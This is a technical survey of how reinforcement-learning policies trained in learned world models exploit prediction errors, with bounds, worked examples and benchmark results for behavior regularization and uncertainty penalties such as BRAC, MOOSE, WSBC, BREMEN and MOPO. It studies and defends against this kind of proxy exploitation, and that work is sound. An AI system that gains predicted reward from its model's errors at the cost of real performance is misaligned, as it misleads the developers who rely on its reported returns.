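# Behavior Regularization and Model-Uncertainty Penalties for Policies Trained in Learned Models

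## How a policy comes to exploit a learned model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behavior to collect more reward. Where real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, developers can instead train the agent in a learned model, a neural network that predicts from past records what each action would lead to. The network's predictions are never exact, so the agent can learn to take actions that the network wrongly predicts will be rewarding. Two kinds of safeguard are common. Behavior regularization keeps the agent close to the behavior that produced the records. An uncertainty penalty lets the agent depart from that behavior but reduces its reward where the predictions are doubtful.

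### States, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds; for a language model playing a text game, the transcript so far). The agent takes an action, and the environment gives a reward and moves to a next state according to fixed transition probabilities. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so an agent with a γ of 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead. The value of a policy is its expected return, and a value function gives the expected return from each state.

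### The training loop

Training in a learned model starts from logged data, a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states. The policy that chose the recorded actions is called the behavior policy, and it may be a human driver, an old controller, or a mixture of several policies.

1. The developer fits the model to the logs. As Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, explain, this is ordinary supervised learning: the network minimizes its squared error in predicting the next state or, if it outputs probabilities, makes the recorded next states as probable as it can.
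2. The policy runs in the model. It picks an action, the model predicts a next state and a reward, and the predicted state becomes the input to the next step. Such a sequence is a rollout.
3. The training algorithm updates the policy, raising the probability of actions that led to high predicted return.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times over, while the model stays as it was.

After step 1 nothing touches the real environment. (When the agent is a language model, the usual word for the learned model is simulator.)

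The problem arises in step 3, because the update uses only a policy's predicted return, which is its real return plus an error. Some policies encountered in training have a high predicted return because they are good, and others because the error happens to favor them. A search for the highest predicted return promotes both. Errors in the other direction do not cancel this out, because the policy avoids whatever the model wrongly predicts will go badly and only misses an opportunity. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent drawn to an overestimated action would try it, fail to get the predicted reward, and learn from the result. A policy confined to the model has no such trials, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out. This leads to model exploitation, in which the policy gains predicted return from the model's errors at the expense of real return.

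*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) illustrates this with a toy task in which an agent must cross a plane from left to right through a small gap in a wall. A strong wind pushes downward in front of the gap and inside it. Data from a random policy barely cover the gap, so a model fitted to them gets the wind wrong there and would probably predict straight movement to the right, as everywhere else. A policy trained in that model would steer straight for the gap and collect the predicted reward for crossing, but in the real environment the wind would carry the agent off course.

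Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published learned model of the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and found that better prediction on recordings did not lead to better walking. The recording released with that model contains 200 seconds of trotting and no falls, so a model fitted to it has no examples of falls to learn from. Singh tested policies in a separate physics simulation. Every model trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still, including one that predicted the test physics one step ahead more accurately than the released model did. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model, all of which predicted better than the original at one and at eight steps, but 13 of them produced failing policies. Some of these failures may be due to poor training rather than exploitation, and Singh built the physics simulation by hand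 and ran nothing on hardware.

The model's own predicted return cannot serve as a check either. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that the policy has been optimizing against the same errors that the check would have to detect.

### How far predicted return can stray

A family of results under the name "simulation lemma" limits how far predicted and real return can differ. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the first in 2002, in work on exploration. In a form that Dann and colleagues give, with J(π) for the real expected return of a policy π, Ĵ(π) for the return the model predicts, and rewards between 0 and R, the lemma reads:

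|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × average of [ reward error + γR/(1 − γ) × transition error ]

The reward error is the distance between predicted and real reward for a given state and action. The transition error is the total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states, which is the share of probability the model puts in the wrong place. If a robot's next step really ends in a fall 30% of the time and the model predicts 10%, with everything else right, the transition error is 0.2. The factor R/(1 − γ) is the largest return any policy could collect. It limits how much return one wrong transition can lose, since that transition may change everything after it. The extra γ appears because a wrong next state starts to matter one step later. The 1/(1 − γ) in front counts the steps at which an error can occur. The effect of transition errors therefore grows with the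 square of the horizon, while the effect of reward errors grows only in proportion to it.

The bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1. Take R = 1, perfect reward prediction and a transition error of 0.01. At γ = 0.9 the bound allows a gap of 0.9 out of a largest possible return of 10. At γ = 0.99 it allows 99 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) trace part of this looseness to the standard proof, which lets the model misplace another 1% of probability at each step until the total exceeds 100%. They prove the tightest bound possible when only the largest model error is known. In the same case, it still allows a gap of just under 50, about half the largest possible return. In their worst case, model error acts like extra discounting. On top of the 1% per step already lost to the discount factor, each step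 carries a 1% chance of losing all later reward.

The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but a developer wants to know how much worse the policy trained in the model is than the best possible policy. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most the sum of two gaps, and hence at most twice the lemma's bound. One gap is exploitation, the amount by which the model overestimates the value of the policy trained in it. The other is a missed opportunity, the amount by which the model underestimates the value of the best policy. A safeguard can widen this second gap by keeping the policy away from good actions that have little data in the logs.

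Keeping runs short limits how much the model's errors can compound. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which deals with simulators for machine-learning agents, proves a bound for runs of H steps that end in a single score between 0 and 1. The error is at most H times the simulator's error per step, capped at 1, plus the error in judging the final state. This growth is linear in H, but 20 steps with a 2% error each still allow an error of 0.4. Luo and colleagues cite compounding as the reason some methods keep rollouts in the model below ten steps. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) go further with language-model agents in text games and software engineering. They cut the imagined continuation to a single decision, so they need no simulator.

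### Low error on the logs is no protection

The average in the lemma is over the states and actions that the trained policy visits, whereas the model was fitted to the average over the logs. Suppose the model has a transition error of 0.001 on 99.9% of logged steps and 0.9 on the remaining 0.1%. Its average error on the logs is only about 0.002. For a policy that spends a fifth of its time in the badly predicted states, the average error is about 0.18, roughly 90 times as large. Training will move the policy toward those states if the errors there raise its predicted return.

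Dann and colleagues measure the mismatch with a coverage constant κ, the largest factor by which any policy under consideration visits a state and action more often than the logs do. The gap between predicted and real return is then at most κ times the gap implied by the error on the logs. In the example, κ is at least 200. If the policy reaches states absent from the logs, no finite κ exists, so the guarantee no longer applies.

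*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma with the transition error averaged over the states that the policy visits in its rollouts inside the model. A developer can list these states but still cannot measure the error, because the real next state for each one is unknown.

Dann and colleagues conclude that average accuracy is the wrong target for a model used to train a policy. A model can be 99% accurate and still fail on one crucial transition that an optimizer learns to visit repeatedly. They propose choosing the model that minimizes the largest gap between real and predicted return over all policies of interest. To find the policy with the largest gap, they set up a second reinforcement-learning problem in the real environment, where the reward at each step is the model's error at that step. The best return in that problem, times a constant, is an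 upper bound on the gap, so an agent trained to maximize the model's error shows where the model needs more data.

Their experiments suggest that the distinction matters in practice. They gave two methods a million real steps each to build a model, then trained a new policy entirely in each finished model and ran it in the real task. One method gathered data with a reward-seeking policy and fitted the model by standard likelihood training. Policies trained in its models failed in three of four control tasks (cart-pole swing-up, pendulum and reacher). Policies trained in the error-seeking method's models came close to the best achievable return in all four. However, the error-seeking method has to collect new real data wherever the algorithm chooses, which they list as a limitation, so it cannot fill gaps in fixed logs.

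### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The simulation lemma concerns the size of an error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, examines whether the model at least ranks policies correctly. It defines a learned model as exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in reality but a lower return in the model. If an optimizer moves from the first policy to the second, return in the model rises while real performance falls.

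The main theorem is that such pairs are essentially unavoidable. It covers every set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it. On any such set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or all policies have the same return. The proof compares the direction of change that raises real return fastest at each policy with the direction that raises predicted return fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If they coincide throughout even a small region, the two rankings must agree everywhere, because return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and what holds for such functions on a small region carries over to the rest. Considering only good policies does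 not avoid the problem, since the theorem also holds on the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best.

The paper's conclusion about finite sets of policies is more pessimistic than its evidence supports. The paper notes that, under mild conditions, a harmless imperfect substitute for the true reward function always exists on a finite set, but that there is no such guarantee for imperfect models. Its counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so the guarantee fails there only because no model can rank the policies wrongly.

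A reversed pair may also be trivial, with a loss too small to notice. The paper therefore defines a relaxed version in which a model counts as ε-exploitable only if the two returns disagree by more than ε in both directions. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with δ for the largest transition error over all states and actions, no model is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) stays at or below a safe horizon:

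H = ½ × [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). For a tolerance of ε = 1 and a largest error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Planning 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance requires a largest error of about one in ten thousand. The formula for H is exact, since beyond H some pair of environments produces a reversal larger than ε. Its weak point in practice is δ, which is the largest error over everything the agent could do, including what the logs don't cover. For a model fitted to narrow logs, δ may be close to 1, which makes the safe horizon little more than one step.

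### Where the safeguards act

The simulation lemma multiplies how often the policy visits each state and action by how wrong the model is there. An uncertainty penalty changes the rewards rather than the visits, subtracting from each predicted reward an amount meant to match the model's error at that point. If this amount is always at least as large as the lemma's error term, averaged over rollouts in the model, then the policy's penalized predicted return cannot exceed its real return. Setting the penalty is difficult because the error cannot be observed and has to be estimated.

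Behavior regularization influences which states and actions the trained policy visits by keeping it close to the behavior policy. The difference between the two policies is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is the average, over actions drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability for the action to the behavior policy's. Suppose the behavior policy turns left or right at a junction with equal probability and the trained policy turns left 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if the trained policy uses an action that the behavior policy never takes.

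Luo and colleagues present a simulation lemma in which this quantity appears directly. Let m be the model's average error on the logs, also in nats, and k the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. Then:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ √2 × γR/(1 − γ)² × √m + 2√2 × R/(1 − γ)² × √k

The developer can estimate m from held-out logs and limit k during training, but the resulting bound is too loose to be of much use. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a divergence of 0.01 nats permits a gap of 28, although no return can exceed 10. Limiting k restricts how much return a reversal can lose, but it does not eliminate reversed pairs. If the behavior policy gives every action some probability, even a tight limit allows all sufficiently small changes to the policy, which is all the theorem on reversed rankings requires.

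Closeness in KL divergence is also stricter than the argument about coverage requires. The model needs data on the actions the policy takes, so the policy only has to stay within the support of the logs, which is the set of state-action pairs that they cover with non-negligible probability. If the logs hold thousands of left and right turns at the junction but no U-turns, both turns are within the support and a U-turn there is not, even if drivers made many U-turns elsewhere. A policy that always turns left at the junction has moved 0.69 nats from the behavior policy, although the logs cover every action it takes there.

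## Keeping the policy close to the logged behavior

A developer who wants to hold a policy near the behavior policy rarely has the behavior policy itself, only the actions it took. The usual procedure is therefore:

1. Estimate the behavior policy. In behavior cloning, a network learns to assign high probability to the logged actions in the states where they occurred. If several people or controllers produced the logs, the clone learns how often each action follows each state in the record as a whole.
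2. Choose a measure of the distance between the trained policy and the clone.
3. Choose where the distance enters training: in the update of the policy, in the rewards, or as a hard limit on which policies the search may consider.
4. Train for predicted return, with a coefficient that sets how much return one unit of distance costs.

*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the published methods on a spectrum from strict imitation to constrained improvement. A KL penalty falls between the two, and its effect on the policy can be calculated exactly.

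### The KL penalty and its solution

Let Q(s, a) be the predicted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Write β for the behavior policy, π for the trained policy and λ for the coefficient. In each state, training looks for the π that maximizes

Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − λ KL(π ‖ β)

where the sum runs over the actions. Writing out the divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm turns this into

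−λ Σ π(a|s) ln [ π(a|s) / ( β(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ) ) ]

The product in the denominator does not sum to 1 over the actions. Dividing it by its total, Z(s), makes it a policy:

π\*(a|s) = β(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Z(s)

The objective then equals λ ln Z(s) − λ KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The best choice is therefore π\*, which is obtained by multiplying the behavior policy's probabilities by exp(Q/λ) and rescaling them to sum to one. *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula and connects it with weighted behavior cloning, in which the policy imitates the logged actions but gives more weight to those with high values. This solution holds for a fixed Q, but Q changes with the policy, so training alternates between updating Q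 and updating the policy.

Suppose the behavior policy turns left or right with equal probability at the junction, and a left turn is worth 1 more than a right turn. The best policy turns left 73% of the time with λ = 1, 90% of the time with λ = 0.455, and almost always with λ = 0.1. The behavior policy never makes a U-turn, so the best policy also gives it zero probability, however high its predicted value.

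A KL penalty protects well against moderate errors in the values of rare actions, but poorly against extreme ones. Suppose the behavior policy makes a U-turn once in 1,000 visits, and the model wrongly values it at 10, compared with 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn. With λ = 1, the best policy under the penalty makes a U-turn 92% of the time. Always taking an action of probability 1/1,000 incurs a penalty of λ ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so a large enough overestimate outweighs it.

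### What each measure forbids

*Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a general form of the objective in which the regularizer can be any term that discourages actions the data do not support. KL is one choice, but the regularizer need not be a fixed divergence from the behavior policy.

Even for KL, the direction matters. KL(π ‖ β), the direction used so far, rules out any action that the behavior policy never takes. The reverse, KL(β ‖ π), averages over the behavior policy's actions. It becomes infinite when the trained policy assigns zero probability to an action the behavior policy takes, but it penalizes new actions only slightly. This makes it poorly suited to preventing model exploitation, where the danger comes from new actions.

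Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares samples of actions from the two policies. A kernel function K scores how similar two actions are. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two samples. MMD can be computed from samples alone, without action probabilities. With the usual bounded kernels it also stays finite, so it never completely rules out an action.

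A support constraint limits the trained policy to actions that the behavior policy takes with probability above a threshold, but doesn't restrict how the trained policy divides its choices among them. The table shows the four measures for two policies at the junction, where the behavior policy turns left and right equally often and never makes a U-turn. The MMD kernel here is 1 for identical actions and 0 otherwise.

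| Measure | Policy that always turns left | Policy with 45% left, 45% right, 10% U-turns |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ β) | 0.69 | infinite |
| KL(β ‖ π) | infinite | 0.11 |
| Squared MMD | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Support constraint | allowed | barred |

The support constraint and KL(π ‖ β) both rule out the U-turns, but only the support constraint lets the policy always take the better turn without a penalty. With this kernel, the MMD from the logs is much smaller for the policy with U-turns than for the one that always turns left.

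*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives a single formula that connects several of these methods. Its objective rewards randomness with a coefficient α and actions likely under β with a separate coefficient λ. The best policy is then proportional to β(a|s) raised to the power λ/α, times exp(Q(s, a)/α). A power of 1 gives the KL solution, a large power gives imitation, and a power of 0 gives a support constraint. Suppose the logs contain 90% right turns and 10% left turns, left is worth 1 more than right, and α = 1. The policy turns left 73% of the time with power 0, 23% with power 1 and less than 0.01% with power 5. With power 0 the formula no longer contains β, so the policy avoids actions absent from the logs only because it is trained solely on logged actions.

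### Regularizing the policy or penalizing the value

Policy regularization applies the penalty only when the algorithm updates the policy, weighing an action's value against the policy's distance from the clone in that state. A value penalty also reduces the reward at every step by this distance, so an action's value includes the penalties for later deviations. This lowers the value of actions that lead to states where the policy would have to depart far from the logged behavior.

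*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) compared the two in a common framework called BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic). BRAC is model-free. It fits a value function to the logs instead of learning a model, and it guards against overestimated values of unfamiliar actions. The tests used four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each robot, a partly trained policy collected five datasets of a million steps each, one without added noise and four with random actions or disturbances mixed in.

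For every variant and robot, Wu and colleagues tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths and kept the combination with the best real return. They also ran an algorithm without regularization and BEAR, an earlier method that combines MMD with a self-adjusting coefficient and four value functions. The average returns over the five datasets were:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
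|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy, without noise | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |
| No regularization | below 0 | 5,883 | 453 | 140 |
| Behavior cloning | 1,251 | 3,908 | 559 | 1,205 |
| BEAR | 2,015 | 5,326 | 1,476 | 2,536 |
| KL, policy regularization | 2,233 | 6,074 | 2,040 | 2,860 |
| KL, value penalty | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |
| MMD, policy regularization | 2,412 | 6,168 | 1,902 | 2,857 |
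| MMD, value penalty | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |

Without regularization, training failed on every robot except HalfCheetah. Regularized policies did far better than the policy that collected the data. The value penalty did slightly better than policy regularization but was slightly more sensitive to its settings.

Much of the added complexity in earlier methods was unnecessary. A fixed penalty coefficient did slightly better than BEAR's self-adjusting one. At its recommended setting, BEAR almost never satisfied the limit on MMD, so the coefficient kept rising and the method became an ordinary penalty with a large weight. Four value functions were only marginally better than two. None of the four divergences tested (MMD, two ways of computing KL, and the Wasserstein distance) was consistently best.

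Wu and colleagues also tried divergences designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit. They suggest that noise in these datasets varies the states more than the actions taken in the same state, so a support constraint would allow little extra freedom. They expect the distinction to matter more in small state spaces, where the same state appears in the logs many times, as happens in the junction example.

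All these results depend on tuning in the real environment, which a developer with only logs cannot do. When Wu and colleagues reused MMD's best settings for KL, KL wrongly appeared worse than MMD.

### Regularization inside a learned model

The same penalties can apply to rollouts in a learned model, but most states in a rollout are predictions, and some resemble nothing in the logs. In those states, the clone's action probabilities are extrapolations, so staying close to them offers little protection.

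Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method called MOOSE that scores the state and the action together. It uses an ensemble, a set of separately trained models of the environment, and a variational autoencoder. This is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on logged state-action pairs should reconstruct familiar pairs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error serves as a measure of how unusual a pair is. Training proceeds as follows:

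1. Start rollouts from logged states and run the policy in each model of the ensemble.
2. Compute the predicted return as a blend of the ensemble's average and its lowest estimate.
3. Add up the reconstruction errors along each rollout.
4. Adjust the policy to raise λ × return − (1 − λ) × total reconstruction error.

A policy may thus choose actions in quite different proportions from the behavior policy, as long as the state-action pairs it visits resemble those in the logs. Swazinna and colleagues considered a KL penalty too restrictive, because a policy that closely mimics another will hardly outperform it. Their alternative assumes that the model's error shrinks as a pair becomes more common in the logs, so it needlessly penalizes rare pairs whose outcomes are easy to predict.

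*Behavior Constraining in Weight Space for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues, 2021) presents weight space behavior constraining (WSBC), which limits the policy's weights and needs no penalty on actions. WSBC first clones the behavior policy into a small network. A swarm of 200 candidate policies then searches the region where every weight is within a fixed distance of the clone's. Each candidate's score is its return over 100-step rollouts, which at every step use whichever of four models predicts the lowest reward.

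Policies with similar weights can still choose different actions. But on the one dataset where the researchers compared the two approaches directly, WSBC's policies had a smaller action distance than policies from a search that explicitly penalized this distance. The policy networks had a single hidden layer of 20 units, so the result may not carry over to large networks.

*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) introduces BREMEN, which starts the policy as a clone of the behavior policy and then improves it in rollouts from an ensemble of learned models. Each update is a trust-region step that limits the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one to a small amount δ. No constraint ties the policy to the behavior policy throughout training, but it stays near the logged behavior because it starts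 there and takes a limited number of short steps.

Matsushima and colleagues bound the resulting drift for an idealized version of the method. After T steps, the total variation distance from the behavior policy is at most the cloning error plus T√(δ/2). For a perfect clone and δ = 0.01, this bound passes 1, the largest possible distance, at the fifteenth step. From then on the bound is uninformative, and only experiments can show how far the policy moves.

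The cloned start mattered a great deal in those experiments. ME-TRPO, an earlier method, also combines an ensemble with trust-region steps but lacks the cloned start. On a million logged steps from HalfCheetah, BREMEN scored 8,055, BRAC 7,192, cloning alone 4,281 and ME-TRPO 1,804. On 50,000 steps, BREMEN still scored 5,823, while BRAC and ME-TRPO fell below zero. But on Ant with 50,000 steps, BREMEN scored 1,347 and cloning 1,270, a difference well within the variation between runs.

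Matsushima and colleagues also replaced the cloned start with an explicit KL penalty and found that the policies moved farther from the behavior policy. That comparison does not show how well a cloned start and a penalty would work together.

### Results on noisier control tasks

Researchers at Siemens developed MOOSE and WSBC and also tested them on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated control problem with delayed effects, complicated noise and hidden variables. MuJoCo's robots, in contrast, follow deterministic physics. The benchmark's 16 datasets of 100,000 steps each came from a bad, a mediocre and an optimized controller, each with varying shares of random actions.

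*Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues, 2022) tests nine methods on these datasets. Each method's score is the tenth percentile of performance among the policies from the last part of training, because a developer with only logs cannot tell which policy is best. TD3+BC and CQL are both model-free. TD3+BC penalizes the squared distance to the logged action, and CQL lowers the estimated values of actions the trained policy prefers to the logged ones. MOPO and MOReL use learned models with safeguards based on estimated uncertainty. The table shows selected results (higher is better), with the share of random actions in the column heads.

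| Method | Bad, 0% | Mediocre, 0% | Mediocre, 60% | Optimized, 0% | Optimized, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSBC | −134 | −71 | −243 | −60.2 | −61.7 |
| MOOSE | −311 | −83 | −71 | −59.8 | −62.7 |
| TD3+BC | −326 | −80 | −74 | −60.3 | −63.7 |
| CQL | −292 | −89 | −80 | −60.9 | −61.3 |
| BRAC | −274 | −117 | −91 | −127 | −99 |
| MOPO | −124 | −102 | −86 | −126 | −90 |
| MOReL | −144 | −122 | −327 | −284 | −327 |

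MOOSE or WSBC came first on 13 of the 16 datasets. MOPO won on the bad controller's datasets with 0% and 20% random actions, and CQL won on the optimized controller's dataset with 80% random actions. WSBC's score of −243 means at least a tenth of its final policies on that dataset did very badly.

MOReL failed because its rollouts often ran for hundreds of steps, far longer than any model of this system could predict. On every dataset with random actions, its policies drove the system to an extreme setting, usually one with no data. Swazinna and colleagues attribute this to noise in the system, which an uncertainty estimate has to distinguish from gaps in the data.

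This is evidence for simple behavior regularization on noisy systems, but the methods compared differ in more than their safeguards. MOOSE and WSBC optimize the return of whole rollouts directly, while MOPO and MOReL pass simulated data to a conventional learning algorithm. The researchers also developed the winning methods themselves. In the 2020 MuJoCo experiments with data from a heavily disturbed expert, MOOSE beat the model-free methods on Hopper (147 against 134 for BRAC) and Walker2d (114 against 92 for BCQ, which picks among actions sampled from a clone). BRAC and BCQ both beat it on Swimmer.

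### Close actions, distant states

Even when a limit keeps the policy's actions close to the logs in each state, its states can drift far from the logged ones over a whole run. If the policy has a 1% chance at every step of taking an action that the logs hardly cover, the chance of at least one such action is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, over 50 steps, and about 63% over 100. After the first one, the run may be in states where both the model and the clone are extrapolating.

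The KL penalty for this is very small. If the behavior policy takes the action once in 10,000 steps, the divergence is 0.036 nats, a tenth of the divergence of the policy that turns left 90% of the time. A log of 100,000 steps would contain about ten examples of the action for the model to learn from.

A series of well-covered actions can also lead to an unfamiliar state. If the behavior policy chooses left or right at random at ten junctions in a row, a policy that always turns left ends up where only one logged run in 1,024 went. Each turn adds a divergence of 0.69 nats, so the ten turns total 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,024. A value penalty includes this sum, with later steps discounted, whereas policy regularization penalizes the divergence at each state separately. This may help explain the value penalty's small advantage in BRAC, though that comparison measured returns, not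 the states visited. In a lower bound on performance by Han and colleagues, the term for shifted states grows with the square of the effective horizon, while the term that holds the states fixed grows linearly.

One response is to regularize state visitation, meaning how often the policy visits each state-action pair in the long run. In *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022) penalize the policy for the distance between its visitation frequencies and those in the logs. They cannot run the policy in the real environment to measure its frequencies, so they use a learned model. They avoid long rollouts, which would be slow and inaccurate, by using the fact that the long-run frequencies stay the same when every pair is moved one step ahead.

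The method therefore takes a state (half the time from the logs, otherwise from a short rollout), has the policy choose an action, uses the model to predict the next state, and has the policy choose an action there too. A discriminator network learns to distinguish these state-action pairs from logged ones, and the policy's objective rewards it for making them indistinguishable.

The results are mixed. On D4RL, a standard collection of logged datasets where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the method scored 208 in a large maze, against 88 for TD3+BC. On a task where a robot hand twirls a pen, with data partly from people and partly from a policy trained to imitate them, it scored 41, and no other method tested scored above 2. But it was well behind on several walking and hopping datasets, scoring 63 on one Hopper dataset against 100 for TD3+BC. Removing the regularizer lowered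 scores most in the mazes and hand tasks. The method still relies on the learned model to predict where an action leads, so a wrong prediction can make an action that leads away from the logged states appear to lead back to them.

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, use visitation differently and without a learned model. They estimate how often the trained policy visits each state relative to the behavior policy, and they relax the penalty where this ratio is high. On the 12 walking and hopping datasets with results for both methods, theirs averages about 69 and BRAC+, a refinement of BRAC, averages about 55. They describe the relaxed penalty as giving the policy freedom in states where confidence is high. However, a high ratio means that the trained policy visits a state more often than the behavior policy did, not that the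 logs contain plenty of data there. The method relaxes the penalty in these states because improvement matters most there, but protecting against model exploitation would require a stronger penalty in them.

Their comparison also includes AlgaeDICE, which penalizes differences in visitation directly. It scored about zero on average, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training one network to maximize what another minimizes. Yang and colleagues' discriminator is trained in a similar way, so this kind of training can work, but it is hard to rely on.

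### When the anchor is misleading

Errors in a clone carry over to every penalty that uses it. Suppose half the logged drivers swerve left around an obstacle (action −1) and half swerve right (action +1). A common kind of clone outputs a single Gaussian, and the best fit to these logs has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is highest, at 0.40, for driving straight into the obstacle, compared with 0.24 for either swerve. A KL penalty to this clone therefore pulls the policy toward an action that no logged driver took and that the model has no data on.

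Swazinna and colleagues suspect that a mismatch of this kind caused BRAC's poor results on the Industrial Benchmark, where the data mix a controller's precise actions with uniformly random ones. With data from the optimized controller and 40% random actions, BRAC scored −165 in the 2022 comparison and MOOSE scored −61. They did not test this explanation separately, and they suggest that BRAC may also do poorly because it estimates its divergence from only a few sampled actions.

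More flexible clones are not limited to a single bell curve, but they have other faults. Han and colleagues compared a Gaussian clone with a variational autoencoder on nine MuJoCo datasets. The two gave similar results on seven, but the autoencoder did clearly worse on two Walker2d datasets. It had assigned too high a probability to logged actions that the researchers had deliberately perturbed, which weakened the constraint where it was needed.

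Some behavior cannot be cloned from the current state at all. The maze datasets in D4RL come from a controller whose choices depend on more than its present position, so the same position can precede different actions for reasons that the clone cannot see. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason why methods based on cloning are likely to fail there. One of them, FisherBRC, scored between −2 and 5 in the three mazes. (A language-model agent trained from a reference policy does not need a clone of that policy, because the developer can compute its probabilities exactly.)

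Keeping a policy close to an accurate model of the logged behavior can also hurt if that behavior was poor. The bad controller in the Industrial Benchmark steers toward a setting with very low reward, and without random actions its logs contain almost nothing else. On those logs, MOOSE scored −311, BCQ −313 and TD3+BC −326, so all three stayed close to a policy worse than random. MOPO, which has no such constraint, reached −124. Swazinna and colleagues point out that almost any departure from this controller is an improvement, so MOPO's score is little evidence of how well its uncertainty estimates worked.

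## Penalizing predictions the model is uncertain about

A developer who can estimate how wrong the learned model is at each simulated step has no need to clone the behavior policy. Most methods get this estimate from an ensemble. Separately trained networks tend to give similar predictions where the logs hold plenty of data and different ones where each has to extrapolate. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use the following procedure:

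1. Train several networks on the logs, each from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and the reward.
2. Start a rollout from a logged state. At each step the policy chooses an action, and one network, picked at random, supplies the next state and reward.
3. Compute an uncertainty score u(s, a) from the outputs of all the networks.
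4. Subtract a multiple of the score from the predicted reward, and store the step.
5. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on a mixture of stored and logged steps, then return to step 2.

The penalized reward is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where the penalty weight λ sets how much reward one unit of uncertainty costs. As with the value penalty in BRAC, an action also loses value if it leads to penalized steps later on.

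### The guarantee and its assumption

If a policy runs in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment afterward, its return is the real one when j = 0 and approaches the predicted one as j grows. Raising j by one replaces a single real transition with a predicted one, which changes the return by the difference between what the policy would go on to earn from the two next states. These changes add up to the gap between predicted and real return. As in the simulation lemma, each change is at most γR/(1 − γ) times the transition error at that step, before discounting for when it occurs.

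Yu and colleagues therefore set λ = γR/(1 − γ) and assume that u(s, a) is at least as large as the transition error for every state and action. The condition given earlier then holds, so a policy's penalized return in the model cannot exceed its real return.

A second result concerns the policy that training produces. Let ε(π) be the discounted total of u along the rollouts of a policy π in the model. If training finds the policy π̂ with the highest penalized return, then for every policy π

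J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ ε(π)

One λε(π) allows for the model underestimating π's return, and the other is the penalty. If γ = 0.9 and R = 1, then λ = 9 and the largest possible return is 10. If u averages 0.001 along the behavior policy's rollouts, then ε is 0.01, and the trained policy can be worse than the behavior policy by at most 0.18. For a better policy whose u averages 0.05, the permitted loss is 9 out of a possible 10, so the guarantee is almost empty. The theorem is therefore useful only for better policies that visit states the model predicts well.

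The theoretical weight also becomes very large at long horizons. At γ = 0.99 it is 99, so a transition error of 1% subtracts 0.99 from a reward of at most 1.

### The score MOPO uses

Because the true error at unlogged states is unknown, MOPO substitutes the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this substitute has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to tune.

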